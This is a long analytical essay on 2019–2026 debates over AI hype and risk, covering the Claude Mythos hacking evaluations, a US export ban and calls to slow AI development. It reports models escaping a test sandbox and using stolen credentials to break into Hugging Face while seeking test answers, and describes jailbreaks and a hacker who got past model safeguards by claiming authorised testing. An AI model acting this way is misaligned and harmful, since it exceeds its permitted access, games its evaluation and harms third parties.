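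OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it acknowledged it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But people surveyed rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already available, so withholding the full model did little good. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

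Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the Mythos announcement the same routine of "scare, hype, release", and points out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. Their history is a good reason to doubt their judgement of danger, or at least to suspect them of exaggerating it, but it is weak evidence about Mythos itself. The important difference, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out, is that OpenAI had only a fear of what people might do with convincing text, while Anthropic had specific software flaws to show. The software's maintainers could confirm and repair a flaw whatever they thought of the model or the company.

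### The case against the alarm

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's former chief AI scientist, responded on April 9 with a post that NewsX reproduced: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." In late 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, LeCun had accused such companies of using fear to win rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

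Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, objected that one prominent test had switched off a standard protection, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he accepted that the demonstration proved the need to get "our regulatory and technical house in order". Some sceptics of AGI thought the alarm was more justified than he did. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported restricting access to the model.

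The evidence about small models came from AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. It gave eight openly available models a piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight recognised the flaw. Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun's post was a reply to AISLE, and Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* relied on the same experiment. But a reader of Newport's article quoted AISLE's warning that it had given the models the faulty function directly, often with hints, and that the results were an upper bound on what the models could do alone. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. The reader also noticed that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because he cited the head of the AI company Hugging Face as a separate source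 when that person had been describing AISLE's work.

Newport's other argument depended on which test he used. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, up from 66.6% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Newport called this solid incremental progress. But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and a test on which models already do well cannot show a large gain. On an Anthropic test involving the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Critics replied that this test had disabled some of the browser's normal protections. Someone could truthfully describe either a modest improvement or a leap by quoting only one of the two tests.

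### The British evaluations

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023, tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results from two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any expert-level task of this kind before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

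The harder kind of test simulates a whole attack on a network the attacker can already access. In a simulation called The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, though it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In a second simulation, Cooling Tower, the target includes industrial equipment. After testing a newer version of Mythos Preview, AISI published further results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

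| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version tested by May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to rank the models. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as three successes against six would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement.

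The simulations had no security staff fighting back, lacked many common defensive tools, and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The columnist Thomas Friedman had written in the *New York Times* that such a tool, if widely available, would let every criminal and terrorist hack any major infrastructure system. His claim went well beyond the evidence and fits the definition of capability hype, although he was trying to warn people, not to sell them anything.

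### Doubling times

AISI also measures time horizons for hacking tasks, much as METR does for software, but it usually requires a success rate of 80%. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. At the revised rate, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold.

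Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend, partly because its test had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could show that the model had a long time horizon but could not measure its length.

Another reason for caution is that AISI had timed people on only about a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limited the computation each model could use so that it could compare old models with new ones, which made the newer ones look weaker than they were. But the faster estimate changed little when any single model was left out, with the doubling time staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's figures for software implied 4.2 months. The exact rate is uncertain,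 but by May 2026 it was hard to argue that progress in this area had stalled after GPT-5.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review published on June 11, 2026 by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, separated the ability to find a flaw in software from the ability to exploit it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both abilities, but much of the public argument treated hacking as one skill.

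The review found a clear jump in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The review also explains why some people had thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several tests were so easy for both models that they could not show a difference.

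The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Investigators had no comparison of older and newer models on an equal budget.

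The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, reported the most sobering result. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found nearly all of curl's flaws. That may be true, but few programs have been checked so thoroughly, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary software. Mozilla, by contrast, compared Mythos Preview to an elite security researcher, and several users valued it for raising fewer false alarms.

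The security company XBOW, which tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts, was also impressed but had reservations. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. But it was mediocre at judging whether a command was safe to run, and XBOW often got equal or better results for less money by giving GPT-5.5 more time.

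### Which criticisms held up

The sceptics were right that AI hacking did not begin with Mythos, since Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. They were also right that nobody had shown Mythos Preview defeating a well-defended network, and that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Several security professionals in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) thought that organisations already had more known flaws than they could check and repair, and that most attackers did well enough without AI. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, saw "a real technical advance" but a large gap between what policymakers feared and what practitioners knew.

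LeCun's charge of "self-delusion" did not hold up, and neither did Marcus's description of Claude Mythos as only incrementally better. Mythos was seven months ahead of an already fast trend, so it was more than a publicity stunt, even if the publicity was useful to Anthropic.

If cheaper models could do the same work as Mythos, as sceptics argued, the danger was more widespread than Anthropic had said, and restricting one model would do less to contain it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill in Addis Ababa who used two older models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave only vague instructions and let the AI work out the rest. This supports the sceptics' claim that AI could do such work before Mythos, but it gives little reason to worry less.

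In June, Marcus observed that the world had not ended. This proves little by itself, because Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos to prevent harm while its partners repaired their software. GPT-5.5 was a fairer test because it was widely released and nearly as capable in several respects, and no catastrophe followed. But it was weaker at exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the test had lasted only a few weeks.

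### From testing agreements to an export ban

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024, under Biden, to let a federal institute test their new models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow the government to test models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, justified the agreements by saying that "rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications".

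Fall did not mention Mythos in that explanation, and the older agreements show that the idea predates the model. But the White House, which had spent 2025 opposing AI regulation, was by then also considering rules for how companies release models after safety testing. Insurance Journal connects this to the alarm over Mythos.

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted version for the general public, Fable 5. Marcus saw this as proof that the danger had been exaggerated in April. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, so the release in itself was not a reversal.

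Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

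The letter cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company examined a demonstration and found that the technique revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

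Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, just as it had earlier had reason to stress how exceptional the model was. Outsiders could not compare its account with the government's. Its defence also resembled the argument sceptics had used against it in April, that other models could do the same things. Anthropic's own claims in April and June are compatible, because the first described everything the model could do and the second described what one jailbreak had exposed. LeCun, who had mocked the alarm, also condemned the order, which he compared to banning the printing press (TechCentral.ie, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026).

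### Lifting the order, and the position in late 2026

The ban lasted 18 days. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that on June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again because appropriate safeguards were in place. On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, subject to conditions negotiated with Anthropic, and the company began restoring access the next day. OpenAI also received clearance on June 26 for a limited preview of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that working with the government fitted the company's practice of gradual release, but added, "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

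The stated reasons for these decisions were cyber risk, national security and safeguards, and nobody in government had to decide whether Mythos reasoned or was on the way to AGI. Evidence about the model's abilities therefore probably influenced policy in 2026, whereas GPT-5's poor reception in 2025 had only suited an existing policy. The link is strongest for the bank meeting, because Hassett gave the reason directly. It is weaker for the June order, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company's relations with parts of the government were therefore already difficult. Without details of the security concern, it is impossible to tell whether the order was proportionate.

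The intervention also contradicted the campaign against state AI laws less than it first appears to. An administration can oppose fifty sets of state rules and still want to control dangerous technology from Washington, but this one had no settled procedure for doing so. Export controls let officials act within hours and change course within weeks, which is useful when they know little, but a company could not know in advance what standard it had to meet. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not follow such a process.

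Uren doubted that such controls could work for long. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out in late January 2026. It competed well on structured security tasks with American models released about two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren concluded that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5, and focus on better defences. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a similar warning that week. This is a strong argument against relying on restriction permanently, but it is less persuasive against a short delay, because even a few months gave the organisations in Project Glasswing time to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

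By October 2026, access depended mainly on who the user was. Anthropic expanded a programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks on hacking-related work, and moved the Glasswing partners into the level for specialised access. This approach addresses a problem exposed by the Addis Ababa case, in which the hacker got past two models' safeguards simply by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. It also lets a private company decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and Washington had not agreed on a law to replace it.

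## Two calls to slow AI development, 2023 and 2026

The export ban of June 2026 affected two models from one company, but people who work on AI have twice asked for a slowdown of the whole field. In March 2023, researchers and public figures, most of them outside the leading companies, called for a six-month pause in training. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Critics of the 2023 call argued mainly that the machines people feared were imaginary. By 2026, after the dispute over Claude Mythos and several break-ins by AI agents, critics were more likely to ask who would profit from the fear.

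### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm, and ways to mark machine-made text and images. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed early, and the number of signatories eventually passed 30,000.

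A much-quoted question in the letter was whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". GPT-4 had shown no such abilities. But the audits, liability and watermarks the letter called for would make sense for much weaker systems, so people could support it without believing in such minds. Gary Marcus signed it although he doubted that language models could reason, because he worried more about unreliable systems in wide use than about superhuman ones.

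None of the leading companies paused. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given it time to catch up with OpenAI. That is a fair reason to discount his signature, but not the signatures of thousands of people who weren't starting AI companies.

### Stochastic parrots

The letter's first footnote cited research including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

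Bender and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Training larger models takes more energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are often the least likely to benefit from the models. Adding more text also does not make the training data more representative. GPT-2's training text, for example, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Developers were also collecting more text than anyone could document, so nobody knew which prejudices a model would learn.

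"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for arguing that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by probability). Readers supply the meaning themselves, and may then trust a text that no one is accountable for.

Only this last argument depends on whether a model understands anything. A model that reasons well could still waste electricity or repeat prejudices. But the slogan became much better known than the rest of the paper, and many people used it to predict what language models would never do. That prediction has failed, since these models now prove new theorems. The arguments about energy, data and accountability have to be judged on other evidence.

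The four researchers replied to the pause letter on March 31, 2023. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds". They thought the real harms were already happening: companies exploited workers and took data without permission, synthetic media spread, and a few people gained more power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

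This was boundary-work over risk, because it separated real dangers from imagined ones and made researchers of present harms the proper advisers to government. The reply also described the race to build larger models as a set of profit-driven decisions. So the argument about motive was there from the start, but it accompanied a claim that the feared machines did not exist.

### Extinction and criti-hype

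On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't propose a policy, set a date or mention a pause, so executives could sign it and continue developing AI.

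Some critics saw the executives' signatures as advertising. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel had given the name "criti-hype" to criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' exaggerated claims of power. One of his examples was the film *The Social Dilemma*, which condemned social media companies for controlling people's behaviour and so assumed that they had the ability they were selling to advertisers. Similarly, a chief executive who says that an AI system might end the world is also telling investors that it will be extraordinarily powerful.

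The charge applies only if the claim about AI's power is exaggerated, since a critic who repeats an accurate warning is right. The charge was reasonable against the 2023 talk of imminent nonhuman minds. It is much weaker against the 2026 claims about hacking, because outside testers had measured that ability. Nobody has measured the chance of extinction, so the charge is harder to prove or dismiss when it is made against warnings of extinction.

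### The distraction argument

Another objection was that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. O'Shaughnessy (2023), who had recently been a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this argument in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. O'Shaughnessy accepted that nobody could prove or disprove the coming of superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field. In theory, governments could deal with both kinds of risk, but they have limited time, money and political capital.

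His best evidence was a set of voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with leading developers that July. They covered only models more powerful than any then in use, so the companies promised little about the products they were already selling. Sam Altman had similarly told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy also warned that fear of superintelligence might justify costly policies, such as licences that small firms could not afford, and would move decisions into security forums that exclude civil rights groups.

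Some of his reasons for doubting rapid progress are less convincing now. He wrote that the credit for supposed AI discoveries belonged to scientists who had recast old problems in a form the software could handle. That was a fair description in 2023, but it does not fit the general-purpose model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in 2026. His argument about priorities doesn't depend on those doubts, because a government can neglect discrimination or privacy whether superintelligence is near or far.

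In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic risks increased worry about those risks without reducing worry about bias or misinformation. Participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than catastrophic ones. But the experiments tested ordinary readers, whereas O'Shaughnessy was writing about officials with crowded agendas. The White House commitments fit his description better than the EU's AI Act, which was adopted a year after the extinction statement and regulates both hiring software and the most capable general-purpose models.

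### From one sentence to Bletchley Park

Ursula von der Leyen quoted the whole extinction statement in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on September 13, 2023, which is the clearest sign that it reached government. She attributed it to leading developers, academics and experts, then proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Two years later, she again relied partly on company executives when she said that AI was about to approach human reasoning.

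British and American leaders also adopted the vocabulary. O'Shaughnessy noted that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of the threat from "superintelligent" AI after meeting company chiefs, and that President Biden recounted a discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". O'Shaughnessy thought this language was beginning to shape policy too, because Britain had planned its upcoming summit around safety instead of labour, privacy or human rights.

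At that summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias. Sunak set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which later tested Claude Mythos, and the governments commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. But Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

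Two days before the summit, Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later used in SB 1047. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers, which counts somewhat against the distraction argument.

The letters' effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which would have drawn officials' attention anyway. Their influence on language is well documented, because leaders repeated the signatories' words. Their influence on institutions is plausible, since the British summit and institute followed within months and addressed the same concerns. The pause letter's main request failed completely. Governments did respond to a warning about future AI by starting to measure AI systems, which was useful even to people who thought the warning overblown.

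### The employees' letter

By July 2026, people warning about AI could cite a specific incident. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, found a previously unknown flaw that gave them internet access, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

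On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 listed signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

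The 2026 request was more modest than the one in 2023, since the signatories did not ask anyone to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later. The wording also let people with different expectations of AI sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google began a comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

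The 2026 signatories had better access to the evidence than most people who signed in 2023. They also had larger financial interests, which made it easier to question their motives.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on September 8, 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

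According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought this because researchers who could see the dangers carried on, believing a competitor would otherwise get there first. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

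The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, attracted almost as much attention. He agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making its goals match what its developers intend) and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

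Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan deserves more weight than the percentage in the same reply. The percentage is a personal judgement with no published calculation behind it, and another expert could give a very different one without making an identifiable mistake. The statement about the plan describes the current state of work that Hubinger leads and knows better than almost anyone, and his employer gains little from the admission.

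### Amodei's two proposals

A few days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet within six to twelve months. His forecast is unusually easy to check because that period ends in September 2027.

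He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about the rest of the 2023 letter, because legislators did not need stronger models to set up regulators, arrange audits or decide who was liable. California passed its first law on the subject two and a half years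 later.

In November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed rules on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the whole field. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

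Some readers thought the plan too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wanted to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

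### Who profits from the warning

Other critics said much less about what AI could do. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, replied to Coxon and Hubinger two days after the resignation in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026). He accepted that the insiders meant what they said and that it "isn't just marketing hype", but he rejected their judgement. He argued that nearly all AI safety researchers belong to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to improving reasoning, and that its members had talked one another into the same extreme beliefs.

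If Karpf is right about the community, a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. But he doesn't count how many safety researchers belong to it, and people can also reach the same conclusion because they have seen the same evidence. Despite his tone, he also wants to slow the industry down. He would do it by opposing data centres, because he expects a reckless race to spoil many useful things. But he doesn't think the industry should be in charge of slowing itself.

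In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf turned to Amodei's proposals, which he said all benefited Anthropic. He noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. His most specific objection was to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf thought that without such a law, evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He had seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator paid a fifth of that for similar work in the same office would probably end up applying for a job at Anthropic.

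This is a strong argument about how to pay and protect evaluators. It is a less fair description of what Amodei wanted, because in his September essay he also asked governments to require the same access at other companies.

David Sacks made the opposite objection. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors. Karpf accused Amodei of trusting companies to regulate themselves, whereas Sacks accused him of using the state against rivals. Both could point to Anthropic's commercial interest, but that interest is little evidence about either plan, because it can be used to explain both too little regulation and too much.

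Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, opposed both self-regulation and a comprehensive new law. He argued that there is no single AI to regulate, only tools with uses in medicine, commerce, war and so on, and that existing law is mostly adequate. He noted that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had both recently stressed the laws already in force. Relying on existing law works well for a faulty medical device, but is harder with an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company. Prosecutors also usually act after the damage is done, while the point of pacing is to act before it.

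Accusations about profit were not new in 2026, and some critics still doubted the models' abilities. Karpf, for example, wrote of an "imaginary tech future". But he could make most of his case while granting that the warnings were sincere, and Sacks's charge did not depend on how capable the models were. One likely reason for the change is that the models' abilities had become harder to deny.

### Testing the argument from motive

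The argument from motive holds that people warn about AI because the warnings help them, so others should not believe the warnings. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a prominent writer in the Rationalist community that Karpf criticises, distinguishes several versions. In these, companies warn about AI to advertise their products' power, to draw attention away from present harms, or in the hope that governments will ban everyone but a few large firms. Alexander calls all of these stories "clearly false".

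His evidence that the fears predate the companies is good. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he was already worried that companies would race one another and neglect safety. He could not have invented his 2013 views to sell a product that came a decade later. But a sincere belief can become convenient, and a person who holds it may stop noticing whether he is acting from conviction or for his own advantage.

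Alexander also points to people who have no financial interest in warning about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Bengio is an academic. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If financial interest discredited an opinion, it would discredit LeCun's reassurance as well as Amodei's alarm.

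The broadest evidence is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. By Alexander's account, they questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

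The survey is evidence against the claim that companies invented the fear, but it does not establish everything Alexander claims. He says that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as company employees, which a single total for a mostly academic group cannot show. Worried people may also have been more willing to respond. In the previous round, in 2023, about 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part. The share who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad varied from 38% to 51% depending on the wording of the question. The outcome in the 2024 question includes permanent disempowerment as well as death, and Alexander mentions no deadline, so the result does not confirm Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years. People who publish papers about AI are also not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

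Alexander adds that such corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb", and recent events give him some support. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its new model was dangerous, and in June the government forced the company to cut off foreign users. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although a company seeking protection through regulation might have welcomed the bill. However, a large company can oppose one rule and still profit from another.

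The argument from motive is much stronger against a proposed remedy than against a warning. Whether AI agents can take over computers across the internet does not depend on Amodei's shares, and independent testers can investigate it. But his choice of remedy could easily reflect his interests. If every American developer had to wait 90 days between models, their order would not change, which would suit whoever is ahead. A Chinese rival that did not wait would gain up to 90 days each time. The rule might therefore help Anthropic against its American competitors and hurt it against foreign ones. Legislators could reduce the conflict of interest by having someone other than the companies write the rules and pay the evaluators.

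### Hype whatever its accuracy

Other scholars think it is a mistake to ask whether the claims are true. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) of the University of Michigan argue that hype is a problem because of its effects, not because it misdescribes AI. By presenting the technology as transformative, inevitable and urgent, the industry gains money and power, spreads its products quickly and leaves the public with little control. They call this AI entrenchment, and think the usual remedy of teaching people to recognise false claims would not affect it. They recommend undermining the promoters' legitimacy and organising to pursue other futures for AI.

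Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves gives a related account in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He uses "deep hype" to mean long-lasting promises about a technology that does not exist yet. Stories about the future make the technology seem desirable and urgent. He argues that ordinary product hype ends when customers try the product, but nobody can try AGI, so when a predicted date passes, the promise moves to a later one and investors can keep funding it. Meanwhile, private companies come to seem naturally suited to shape humanity's future, and democratic regulation comes to seem like an obstacle.

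Both accounts explain something that fact-checking misses. A chief executive who accurately predicts a breakthrough also gains influence over how governments respond to it, and von der Leyen's forecast was poorly supported but turned out largely right. The deep hype account fits AGI better than it fits hacking or mathematics, where people have been able to try the products and measure them.

A government, however, can't leave aside whether the warnings are accurate, as a sociologist can, because it has to decide whether to allow the next training run. If the danger is imaginary, an emergency law would needlessly hand power to a few companies. If the danger is real, refusing to act because the warning serves the industry would leave people exposed to it, and the industry would still be powerful. Concern about the industry's power is also a reason to support some of the insiders' proposals.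 Compulsory audits and a government's right to block a training run would reduce companies' control over their own products, provided the companies did not choose the auditors.

### Washington's response

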